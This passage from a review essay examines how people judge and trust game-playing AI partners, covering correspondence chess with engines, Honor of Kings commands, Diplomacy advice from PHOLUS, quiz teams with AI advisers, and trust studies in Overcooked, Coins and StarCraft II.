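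Draws also hide differences between players. They made up 39% of games in conventional tournaments, 54% in centaur tournaments and 77% in engine tournaments. When most games are drawn, a player may contribute good ideas that don't affect the results.

### What correspondence champions say they add

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to improve on an engine, because players typically get 50 days for every ten moves. The international federation allows them to use engines. In *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), Leonardo Ljubičić, a Croatian engineer who had just become the 28th world correspondence champion, explains what he thought people still contributed.

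Ljubičić said that people choose the opening and steer the engine towards some kinds of position and away from others. His rating in ordinary chess was about 2200, and he put the engines above 3300. He would score about 0.2% of the points against such an opponent in a normal game, according to the Elo formula. He acknowledged that it was hard to judge the moves of players so much stronger than himself, so he stayed with one or two engines whose habits he knew. He advised against leaving an engine to run for hours and then copying its move. He said that watching it search showed him where it was making progress and where it was stuck.

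In one game from the world championship final, Ljubičić was aiming for a particular position before he made his first move, and he reached it 21 moves later. At move 30 his engines recommended a rook move, but he noticed that their evaluation of his position did not improve as they searched more deeply. He took this as a sign that he needed another plan and brought his king into play instead. He then spent many nights looking for a clear win without finding one, and the engines' calculation gradually wore his opponent down.

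His evidence for overruling the rook move came from the engines' own search as well as his feeling for chess. The search showed signs that their plan was failing, which a player rated 2200 can recognize without being able to outplay the engines. A player needs this kind of specific evidence when the odds are 29 to 1 against her.

The Washington Times (2016) gives Ljubičić's score in the final as four wins, no losses and 12 draws. Readers of the interview disagreed about how much credit he deserved. Edward Labate, who had given up correspondence play as engines took over, compared him to someone who brings a forklift to a weightlifting contest. Labate put the engines' share of the work at 99% and asked whether Ljubičić could draw even one game without them.

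Ljubičić adds something to his engine if he scores more than someone who always plays the first choice of the same engine, on the same computer and with the same amount of time. This holds even if the engine does 99% of the work. Fischer argues in *A 30 month tournament* that the top players' continuing success proves that they do more than copy engine moves. But success over many years could also come from better computers and more patience, and the published results do not separate these from judgement.

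Since then it has become harder to add anything. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, with two more wins than losses. One of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In 1996, before engines had much influence, he won a tournament with nine more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a win. He attributes this to powerful home computers, shared databases, complete solutions for endings with up to seven pieces, and engines that evaluate positions with neural networks.

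Edwards could still outdo the engines a few years earlier. In one game, a book on the opening and the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting ending was a draw, because his opponent could block the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win. The engines had not searched far enough to detect the difference. In another game, from 2017, he found a new twelfth move himself and used a computer to confirm it.

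The rise in draws fits the view that players should simply follow the engine, but does not prove it. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a person who follows her engine and a person who improves on it slightly will both draw nearly every game, so we can no longer tell from the results which of them plays better. The draws do show that overruling the engine now rarely improves a player's result.

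Edwards thinks people may still have a chance in positions with fixed pawns, where a plan can take longer to carry out than an engine can search. He tried this in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to induce Osipov to push one pawn down the board, and then expected to break through on the other side. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn close to its final stop. He believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules of chess let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards gave up the plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

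## Whether players can tell good advice from bad

Ljubičić rejected his engines' rook move only after watching their search stall. A player without such a clue has to judge a recommendation mainly by how it looks. If players can do this well, they are using judgement when they follow a strong agent, and they may be right to reject a confusing partner. Otherwise they are following blindly, even when the agent happens to be good, and a worse agent would mislead them just as easily.

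A player may judge agents well but individual recommendations poorly. She may notice within minutes that an agent plays badly, yet miss the one bad recommendation in fifty from an agent that is usually right. Researchers have mostly compared good agents with bad ones or measured how much advice people take, so they know more about how players judge agents than about how players spot a good agent's mistakes.

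### Calls from strong and random teammates

In Honor of Kings, players clearly recognised a bad teammate. Gao and colleagues tested 30 experienced participants, 15 from the top 1% of players and 15 from the top 30%. The participants played alongside several types of agent without knowing which type they had.

Each command is one of the game's map signals, such as "come and kill the dragon", and specifies a task and one of the 144 squares into which the researchers divided the map. They chose the 20-second limit because people usually complete about 80% of such plans in that time. A neural network trained on human players' commands generated the agents' commands.

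The strongest agent used another network, trained through self-play, to estimate the value of every command it received, and carried out the one it rated highest. A second agent picked commands at random. The table shows how often participants acted on the commands they received.

| Sender of the command | Ordinary players acted on | Top players acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 73.4% | 78.5% |
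| Players of their own level | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| Random agent | 41.1% | 35.7% |

Both groups treated the strong agent much like a human teammate and ignored most of the random agent's requests. Top players distinguished the two agents more sharply, with a gap of 43 percentage points compared with 32 for ordinary players. The figure for ordinary players responding to each other is less reliable. It presumably comes from other games, because in the matches Gao and colleagues describe, an ordinary player always had four agents as teammates.

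Some responses, especially those to the random agent, were probably coincidences, since a player may already have been on her way to the dragon when the command arrived. Such coincidences should be even more common with the strong agent, because it had learned to send the commands that people send. Players may have followed it because its commands were what a sensible human would ask for, so their responses don't show whether people would recognise a good plan that no human would think of.

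The response rates also don't show whether players judged each command or just the agent that sent it. The random agent chose its own tasks erratically, so a player who saw this could have decided to ignore all its commands, including any good ones. Gao and colleagues asked top players to rank three commands in one game scene, and the rankings matched the strong agent's choices. This suggests that experts can judge individual commands, though a single scene is weak evidence.

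The strong agent acted on 73% of commands from top players, 61% from ordinary players and 34% from the random agent. Top players acted on 36% of the random agent's commands, so they were about as selective as a program that had learned the value of commands by trying to win. This similarity makes it more likely that the players were rejecting bad commands, though it doesn't prove that either the players or the agent was right.

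### Win rates as more people joined

The table shows how often mixed teams won against five standard agents, which followed only their own commands.

| Team | With standard agents | With random agents | With strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

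Win rates fell as people replaced stronger agents, whichever type of agent remained, so the agent types are best compared within a row, where the number and level of the people stay the same. Compared with the standard agents, teammates that could weigh people's commands raised the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, and teammates that chose at random lowered it by 5 to 18. Only teams of one top player and four strong agents won more than half their matches, so the agents kept their advantage over people with one expert on the team, but not with two or three.

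Because people and the agent could both send commands, these gains cannot be credited to the players' judgement alone. Teams could have done better because people followed the strong agent's good commands, because the agent followed theirs, or both. Separating these effects would require matches in which only one side could send commands.

### Diplomacy advice that players seldom accepted

Diplomacy gives people far longer to consider advice than a 20-second command does. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and write their moves in secret, then all the moves take effect at once. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave an adviser called PHOLUS to 41 people, some veterans and some who had never played, over 12 games with ten minutes for each turn.

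PHOLUS advises players by showing them the moves and messages that Cicero, an agent from Meta, would have chosen in their position. Gu and colleagues call Cicero superhuman, while its makers described it as human-level when they announced it. Cicero also played in the 12 games and won eight. Its strength lies in its moves, since earlier research found that people were still better at communicating. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

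| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Going by the table alone, even beginners rejected two-thirds of the moves recommended by a very strong player. But Gu and colleagues also compared the moves a novice had entered with the advice. They calculated

agreement = number of the player's moves that match the advice ÷ number of her moves

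so a player with three units who moves two of them as PHOLUS recommends has an agreement of 67%. At the start of a turn, novices' agreement averaged 80%, and in 46% of cases their whole set of moves matched.

Agreement can be high while acceptance is low, because a player who has already entered the recommended move has nothing to accept. PHOLUS also recalculated its advice every time the player sent a message, so in one turn it could recommend several different moves for the same unit, only one of which she could play. This may be why the acceptance rate for novices covers 872 recommendations and the agreement figures cover only 333.

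Still, 80% is surprisingly high for people who barely knew the rules. Many units have only a few sensible moves, which would produce some agreement by chance. PHOLUS also took into account the player's messages and entered moves, so part of the agreement may come from the adviser adapting to the player.

By the end of a turn, agreement with the advice had fallen by 10% and complete matches by 8%. Gu and colleagues conclude that novices did not follow the advice blindly. The novices did keep revising their plans, but the figures do not show that the revisions were wise, because agreement also falls when a rival talks a novice out of a good move. The researchers did not grade the recommendations as right or wrong, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance can be calculated.

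In a survey after the games, veterans gave more specific reasons for their low acceptance of the advice. They said that it often matched what they already planned, but that it was short-sighted in complicated positions and ignored how allies might work together. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that when a player wanted an alliance, PHOLUS sometimes recommended a move that the intended ally would see as hostile. The veterans had noticed a real fault in the part of the game where people still had the advantage.

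### How unaccepted advice can still help

Players often reworded the messages PHOLUS suggested, so counting only exact copies would miss some uses of its advice. For example, when PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", which proposes that two units block each other there, the player asked, "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?"

To find such cases, the researchers used a program that compares the meanings of two sentences and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The Galicia pair scored 0.74. Scores in the middle of the range are less informative. One pair scored 0.56, and both of its messages turned down a proposal for the same reason. Another scored 0.55, but in that pair PHOLUS suggested warning Turkey of a Russian attack, while the player told Turkey about her own plans for a different unit.

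Recommended moves can also influence a player who does not copy them. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a player controlling Austria was considering an attack in the Balkans, and PHOLUS recommended a more defensive opening. The player followed neither plan exactly, but allied with Italy against Turkey and kept a unit back in case Russia attacked. The recommendation may have alerted the player to a danger they had overlooked.

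Another player ignored advice from PHOLUS and did well. Playing as Italy, this player had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. PHOLUS suggested answering Russia's complaints with excuses. The player instead asked Turkey for military support, got it and held the city. The player judged this particular advice and found something better, but one success does not show how often players managed this.

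Advice had a small effect on results. A statistical model of the supply centres gained or lost each turn gave a coefficient of about −0.05 for turns without advice, so a player would lose one centre in twenty turns. Players did best with both kinds of advice, somewhat less well with move advice alone, and worse with message advice alone. Since they accepted so few messages word for word, any benefit from adding messages to moves must have come mostly from reading or rewriting them. But if reading messages helps, it is odd that message advice alone seemed to do harm. The effects are so small that the differences between the kinds of advice may not be reliable.

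### Quiz teams with two advisers

Quiz answers are plainly right or wrong, unlike moves in Diplomacy. *AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, through 24 matches with 16 AI agents. The agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly, so none was superhuman. Teams knew the agents only by nicknames and picked two before each round or match.

On the relevant questions, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw their two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The study defines the two errors as follows.

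under-reliance = the probability that a team keeps its first answer, when that answer was wrong and at least one agent had the right one

over-reliance = the probability that a team changes its first answer, when that answer was right and at least one agent was wrong

The overall rates of under-reliance (3.9%) and over-reliance (1.7%) were low, but both rose sharply in particular situations. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

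| Team's first answer | Agents | Team's confidence | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one agreed | Any | 604 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Right | Neither agreed | Confident | 56 | 5 (8.9%) |
| Right | Neither agreed | Unsure | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Wrong | One agreed | Confident | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Wrong | One agreed | Unsure | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Wrong | Neither agreed | Confident | 157 | 13 (8.3%) |
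| Wrong | Neither agreed | Unsure | 810 | 6 (0.7%) |

When a team had the right answer but neither agent supported it, the team gave it up in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%). The rate for unsure teams was 50%, but this is based on only six cases, so it is plausible that they gave way more often, though how much more is unknown. Unsure teams also had good reason to doubt themselves when both agents disagreed with them, because teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, while a randomly chosen agent's were right 59% of the time.

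In 20 of the 39 missed opportunities, one agent had supported the team's wrong answer and the other had given the right one. The study counts these cases as under-reliance because the team ignored a correct agent. But the team had also listened to an incorrect agent that agreed with it, so under-reliance is hard to separate from over-reliance in these cases.

The overall rates are probably too low. The under-reliance rate covers 998 cases, which is more than could have occurred, because teams' first answers were wrong in only about 824 of the 1,440 decisions. The over-reliance rate also seems to include cases where both agents agreed with a correct first answer and so could not have misled the team. The differences between situations are large enough to hold despite these problems, but the difference between 3.9% and 1.7% may not be.

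The final scores are better evidence of judgement. Teams ended with 81.7% of answers right. Following one of their two agents at random would have scored 59.4%, and always following the right agent when either was right would have scored 77.6%. Teams did better than this because they also kept right answers of their own and sometimes found an answer that neither they nor the agents had started with.

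### What the quiz players went by

The quiz players mostly recognised good answers from their own knowledge. The researchers looked at cases where a team changed its answer, agreement between the two agents had not settled the matter, and at least one available answer was right. Teams relied on their own knowledge in about three-quarters of these cases, and were right in 91% of those. They relied on an agent's confidence score in 11 cases and were right in only six.

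A quiz player who can't recall a name may still see that it fits every clue once someone suggests it. In such cases, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Centaur chess players rely on a similar advantage when they test an engine's move, but they may not be able to tell whether the move is good until many moves later.

Explanations did not always help people find the right answer. Answers were more likely to be correct when their explanations showed a good grasp of the question, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Only explanations that cited specific clues as evidence were both a good sign of a correct answer and persuasive to players.

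With practice, teams got better at choosing between agents that disagreed. They chose the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end, and they improved most on hard questions. Teams that were good at quizzes did not always use the agents well. One of the strongest teams took too little of the agents' advice, and one of the weakest took too much.

In another part of the game, agents could answer on the team's behalf before anyone had seen their answer, unless the team had muted them. One agent, 90% confident, interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents. But players recognised a bad agent by its mistakes, and 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the agent had already lost the team points.

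### When players misjudge their advisers

In Connect Four, a game of lining up four discs, players could tell stronger agents from weaker ones but relied poorly on all of them. Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?*, paired participants with agents that had low, medium or high amounts of training. On each turn of ten games, a participant proposed a move, saw the agent's recommendations and then made a final move.

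Participants with the highly trained agent got better at first but soon stopped improving, because they relied on it uncritically. Those with weaker agents relied on them too little. Showing recommendations as probabilities instead of a single choice made no difference. Participants had evidently noticed which agents were good, but they trusted the good agent almost completely and neglected what the weaker ones could still contribute. In Lee and See's terms, they did not adjust their trust enough from move to move.

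People do not always notice a weak adviser. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies. Those who relied on a low-quality AI adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they could on their own. Their results recovered once the researchers revealed how well the adviser performed. A high-quality adviser helped whether or not participants knew its quality.

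The study attributes part of this overreliance to participants' expectations of what AI can do. These expectations can last longer where advice is hard to check. A bad move in Connect Four may lose the game a few turns later, and a ridiculous quiz answer is obviously wrong, but a transcript contains no comparable sign that the adviser was wrong. Honor of Kings players could also see how their teammates behaved, which made a random agent easier to spot.

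Even when players know that something went wrong, they may correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a naval game with two AI advisers. Every minute, one recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player had five aircraft for up to seven rounds, and the effects of a decision could take several rounds to appear. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 participants.

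The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but participants scored best when they waited and sent defenders gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same approach to defence. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions, and therefore the wrong adviser.

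The evidence that participants changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence about where they placed the blame. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a participant who delayed her attack may have correctly concluded that her defence was too weak and kept aircraft in reserve. Participants also reported how much they trusted each adviser and when they thought it had been wrong, but Parakh and Feigh have not yet analysed these answers. Some participants did change their defence. Those who had followed a pattern like the defensive adviser's changed their overall strategy after bad games more often than the most cautious players did.

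The researchers identified the best strategy from the scores they observed, so a better one may exist. They also point out that once a participant departed from the advice, the game went differently and the advisers' recommendations changed. Neither adviser was superhuman, and both sometimes gave poor advice. The game resembles a match of Dota 2 or Honor of Kings, where a team may lose ten minutes after the decision that caused the defeat.

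The advisers in the "deception chess" games were people. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player rated very roughly 800 to 900 faced a computer opponent with advice from three players rated about 1500 to 1600. One adviser wanted him to win and two secretly wanted him to lose, and he knew that some of the advice was dishonest. He won, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. A beginner with the same mix of advisers lost a second game.

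### Rare mistakes by a strong agent

A player needs little evidence to recognise a hopeless teammate. Suppose that nine in ten of a good teammate's calls seem sensible to her, and four in ten of a random teammate's. If she starts out thinking both kinds equally likely, and only two of the first five calls seem sensible, the teammate is about 43 times as likely to be random as good. She doesn't have to judge any single call reliably, because the evidence from several calls adds up. This is enough to explain why players ignored the random agent in Honor of Kings and why quiz teams muted their worst agents.

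When a good agent makes a rare mistake, the player has no pattern of errors to go on. She has to recognise the mistake from one recommendation, even though the agent's record gives her reason to trust it.

None of these experiments measured how often players catch a superhuman agent's rare mistakes. The Honor of Kings and Diplomacy researchers did not grade individual recommendations. The quiz study did, but its agents were wrong so often that players had constant reason for caution, and the players usually knew enough to check the answers. Dunning and colleagues' participants came closest to working with an agent that rarely errs, and they stopped questioning the strongest agent, which suggests that they would miss its occasional errors.

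Connect Four would allow a stricter test because computer scientists solved the game in the 1980s, so a program can grade every recommendation exactly, even a strong agent's. The chess examples from Edwards and Ljubičić show that an expert with days to consider each move can sometimes catch a superhuman engine's mistake, but they don't show how often experts miss mistakes or reject good moves.

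## Whether reported trust follows winning, being helped or being in charge

Players who cannot spot a strong agent's rare mistakes still form an opinion of the agent. If their trust depends on whether the agent turns out to be right, it is a rough guide to the agent's quality. If it depends on feeling helped or in charge, players can end up trusting an agent that pleases them more than a better one that ignores them.

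Reported trust may not depend mainly on winning. Sheever warmed to a bot that followed her into a mistake, and Siu and colleagues found only a weak link between an agent's Hanabi score with people and how those people rated it. Testing whether trust follows winning, being helped or being in charge requires cases where these explanations predict different results, such as an agent that helps its partner more but wins less.

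### An agent retrained to help its partner

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* describes such an agent for Honor of Kings. The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Winning was among the five most popular goals, but a high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance, got more votes. The players also wanted to take part in more team fights, collect more resources and have more highlights, such as killing several enemies in quick succession. The researchers then retrained Wukong, an agent that easily beats strong human players, to help its partner with these four personal goals while still trying to win.

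The difficulty was to work out how much the agent had contributed. A good player gets kills without help, so an agent rewarded for its partner's kills could collect rewards for doing nothing. The researchers therefore began by estimating how well the player would have done anyway. A program that imitates human play stood in for the player and teamed up with the original agent. From these matches, a neural network learned V(s), the personal reward that the player can expect from situation s onwards. When the retrained agent takes action a, its contribution is

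gain(s, a) = player's expected reward after a − V(s)

Suppose the player can expect 3 points of personal reward. If the agent leaves a monster for her to kill and she can now expect 5, the gain is 2. If the agent does nothing useful and she gets her usual 3, the gain is zero. Training then favours actions with a high value of

A(s, a) + α × (gain(s, a) − average gain of the helpful actions in s)

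where A(s, a) measures how much the action improves the team's prospects, and α, which the researchers set to 2, is the weight given to the player's goals. An action that gives her nothing falls below the average of the helpful ones, so it counts against the agent unless it does enough for the team.

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent on the player's rewards without subtracting what she would have earned anyway. In simulated matches, this agent followed its partner for the whole game and won far less often. The agent trained with the subtraction won only slightly less often than the original.

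The 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. In each match, a player had either four original agents or four retrained ones as teammates and did not know which. After each match, the players rated their teammates from 1 to 5. For overall preference, a 3 meant that playing with the agents was about as good as playing with people.

| | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, retrained agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, retrained agents |
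|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating: reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups clearly preferred the retrained agents, although they won fewer matches with them. The weaker group had better personal scores with the retrained agents than the top players had with the original ones.

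The fall in wins is less certain than the players' preference for the retrained agents. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches in each column, and with so few matches, differences of 5.3 and 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The fall is probably real, though, because the simulated matches also showed a small one. Either way, the retrained agents did not win more often, so winning cannot explain why players preferred them. Players received $5 per match and another $2 for a win, so the fall in wins cost them only about ten cents a match. The experiment cannot show how many defeats they would accept in return for help.

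The researchers did not ask about trust, but the ratings for reasonable behaviour are more relevant to it. Players found much of the original agents' behaviour unreasonable, even though those agents won at least as often. So players seem to have judged how sensible an agent was partly by what it did for them. One said that the original agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

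This judgement may have been reasonable, since a teammate that competes for a monster is a bad teammate to a player who wants a high personal score. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. The original agents were not trained to do this, and players may have rated them lower for not helping as promised.

The researchers slowed these agent teammates' reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them down to the level of strong human players, so none of them was superhuman during the test.

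### Feeling in charge

In the hand-and-brain chess experiment, 21 players partnered with Maia, which played at only club strength (1500 Elo), against programs rated close to the players' own level. On every turn, the player chose whether to name the piece or move it. Afterwards, Nargund and colleagues asked the players how much they trusted Maia.

Trust averaged 3, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 6. Nargund and colleagues read this as a lack of trust, though they call the same average neutral for how well the partners' ideas matched. The 13 players who won gave an average of 3.36, and the eight who drew or lost gave 2.44. With so few players, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.117). Winners also gave higher ratings on the other three scales, but only the difference in cohesion, or feeling like a team, was statistically significant (2.82 against 1.94, p = 0.025), and one result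 of that strength from four tests is weak evidence.

Even if winners trusted Maia more, the reason may be that Maia was more useful to them rather than the win itself. Maia's strength was fixed, while stronger participants faced stronger opponents. A participant rated 800 had a partner far stronger than their opponent, which made winning easier and gave them good reason to trust Maia. For a participant rated 2000, Maia was the weakest player in the game. The comparison of winners with the rest does not adjust for this difference.

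In interviews, many players said they felt more in control when naming the piece than when making the move. The hand decides where the piece goes, but by naming a pawn, a player can stop an unreliable partner from losing the queen. After an early move by Maia lost a knight, one player named the piece from then on, to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in".

Yet the players did not insist on the role that gave them this feeling, making the move on 609 of 1,167 turns and naming the piece on the other 558. Several were glad to let Maia narrow their options in the opening or when they were short of time. Before playing, 13 of the 21 said they would rather name the piece with a weaker or equal partner, while 14 would rather make the move if their partner was more than 100 points stronger. They seem to have wanted control mainly when they doubted their partner. If so, taking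 charge was a response to low trust, and they would presumably have done it less with a partner they knew to be superhuman.

The players' opinions of Maia depended heavily on how they explained individual moves. One took a puzzling move as a sign that Maia might see further ahead. Another became convinced it was playing badly on purpose. A third tested Maia when a piece was under attack, by choosing to make the move and seeing whether Maia would name that piece. Such tests are a sensible way to learn about a partner of unknown strength, but a 400-rated player can only test for things they already understand.

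Choosing roles freely did not obviously improve play. Players lost an average of 0.79 of a pawn on turns when they switched roles, compared with 0.60 when they kept the same role. They may have switched when they were already confused, so switching may not have caused the worse moves.

An experiment with a cooking game, Overcooked, tested the effect of control more directly. Two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, built an agent with adjustable settings. A player can encourage or discourage it from putting onions in the pot, plating soup or delivering dishes, or leave each setting neutral. During training, the agent received the team's reward plus a bonus or penalty for each of these actions:

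agent's reward = team's reward + w₁ × deliveries + w₂ × onions + w₃ × plates

Here each quantity is a count of the agent's own actions. The weights changed at random between games and the agent could see them, so it learned to adjust its behavior to them. A player can then choose the weights herself.

Participants found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could set its behaviour. This is the clearest evidence that being in charge improves people's opinion of a partner. Some of the improvement may reflect better teamwork, because a player who likes plating soup can tell the agent to leave the plates alone, so the two get in each other's way less. Participants also rated effectiveness and enjoyment rather than trust. A player may enjoy a partner that does as she asks and still doubt its judgement when it acts on its own.

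### Whose side the partner is on

The chess player who suspected sabotage questioned Maia's intentions as well as its skill. Psychologists call the first judgement warmth, meaning how much another person or agent seems to share one's interests, and the second competence, meaning how well they can act on their own.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) varied both qualities in agents playing a game called Coins. Two players are each assigned a colour and collect coins in those two colours. In the original version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. The researchers trained selfish agents, which took every coin, and prosocial ones, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones.

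Across three studies, the 501 participants saw the prosocial agents as warmer and the steady agents as more competent. In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents and said which they preferred. They tended to prefer agents they had scored more with, but their impressions of warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than their scores did (0.44 versus 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means perfect prediction).

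In both this study and the second, people liked an agent less if it seemed more competent. They did not necessarily dislike skill itself, since a steady selfish agent takes more of other people's coins than a clumsy one. The effect remained when the researchers took scores into account, but scores from one-minute games are only a rough measure of how much harm an agent can do.

In the third study, 301 people each played one game with one agent and then decided whether to play another with it or alone. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the choice affected how they spent the next game, and their pay depended on their points. Perceived warmth again predicted the choice, while perceived competence made no measurable difference. Impressions predicted the choice better than scores did, at 0.24 compared with 0.10 on a similar scale.

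In Coins, players judge an agent's warmth partly by results, because an agent that leaves a player's coins alone is better for her score. People may also like such an agent because it gives way to them. One participant described a prosocial agent as "easy to pick on", and another admitted stealing from one and feeling bad about it.

Experiments can also vary how warm a player seems without changing how the player behaves. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, gave 400 Americans ten tokens each and asked how many they would send to another player. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the other player decided how much to return. Participants knew the other player only from a short description, which presented them as a human or an AI agent, rated their skill at 1 or 10 out of 10, and described them as either a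 partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent out for themselves.

| Other player | Well-meaning partner | Self-interested opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 tokens sent | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that participants trusted a well-meaning AI agent as much as a well-meaning human, but a self-interested AI agent much less than a self-interested human. Skill mattered much less than intentions. Averaged over humans and AI agents, participants sent 5.56 tokens to a highly skilled player and 4.89 to an unskilled one. The researchers had expected skill to matter more than intentions for AI agents.

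Samson and Zaleskiewicz's game gave warmth a large advantage, though, because the sender's only risk is that the other player keeps the money, which depends on that player's intentions. It is also unclear what skill means in this game, since a skilled receiver might be one who is good at keeping the money. Samson and Zaleskiewicz also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people solving a chess puzzle as a team trusted competent teammates more than incompetent ones, and AI teammates more than human ones.

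The results are consistent with each other if people judge a teammate by whichever trait could hurt them. In a chess puzzle, both teammates want the solution, so the risk is a bad move. In Coins, the risk is that the other player is selfish. Honor of Kings has both risks, because teammates share the victory but compete for kills and resources. Players had reason to care whether a strong teammate would use its strength to help them or itself.

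### Telling people that an agent is superhuman

Players can also judge an agent's strength by what others tell them. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) studied the effect of telling people that a StarCraft II agent is superhuman. In this strategy game, players build and command armies in real time, so acting quickly is a great advantage. The agent was the participants' opponent, so the study provides no direct evidence about teammates. They also describe the agent as professional-level, so it may not have been able to beat the best players.

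After a match, 32 people rated their opponent's fairness and their trust in it from 1 to 5. Trust meant being willing to play against it again or to rely on its insights to improve. Some people faced the superhuman agent knowing about its abilities, and others faced it without being told about them. A comparison group faced a human-level opponent, which Chua and colleagues describe as an AI in one place and as human in another.

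| Human participants | Trust: human-level opponent | Trust: superhuman, not disclosed | Trust: superhuman, disclosed | Fairness: not disclosed | Fairness: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.80 | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Intermediate players | 2.00 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Experts | 1.33 | 3.25 | 4.60 | 3.75 | 3.00 |

Novices and experts trusted the agent more when they knew it was superhuman, while intermediate players trusted it less. All three groups thought it was less fair. If these differences are real, hearing about an agent's strength can raise trust even if its play doesn't change, and even among people who feel the contest is unfair. Trust in this sense is close to a belief in the agent's ability.

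However, these numbers are weak evidence, because dividing 32 people among nine combinations of skill and opponent leaves only three or four in each. In a group of four, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by a full point.

Most of the paper's statistical results come from simulated players rather than human participants. Chua and colleagues had Google's Gemini model play the part of novices and experts with prescribed habits, such as overreacting to recent losses. Disclosure raised trust from 2.45 to 4.50 among the simulated novices and from 1.70 to 4.35 among the simulated experts. It also raised their fairness ratings, from 1.85 to 3.65 and from 1.55 to 3.45 respectively, whereas the human participants' fairness ratings fell. Because the simulation got the direction of the fairness change wrong, it is poor support for claims about how disclosure affects people's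 trust.

The human ratings agree with what the chess players said before their games, when most were willing to let a stronger partner choose the piece. They also resemble the behaviour of Klingbeil and colleagues' participants, who followed advice too readily when they knew it came from an AI. People may therefore trust an agent because of its reputation for strength, before it has helped anyone or won anything.

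### Comparing the explanations

The experiments measured different things, which limits how far they can contradict one another.

| Game | What differed | What people rated or did | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honor of Kings | Help with personal goals | Preference, reasonable behaviour | Being helped |
| Hand-and-brain chess | Result of the game | Trust | Winning, weakly |
| Overcooked | Control over the agent | Effectiveness, enjoyment | Being in charge |
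| Coins | Selfishness and clumsiness | Preference, choosing to play again | Being helped, with some effect of score |
| Trust game | Described intentions and skill | Tokens sent | Expecting to be helped |
| StarCraft II | Disclosure of strength | Trust, fairness | Reputation for strength |

Being helped is the best-supported explanation, because three experiments varied it and found large effects. But being helped overlaps with getting good results. The retrained agents in Honor of Kings raised their partners' personal scores, and the prosocial agents in Coins left more points for the other player. Trust may therefore have followed players' own results rather than the team's. The Coins studies give some evidence against this, because impressions of warmth predicted preferences even after the researchers controlled for scores. However, those impressions may have reflected the scores players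 expected in future.

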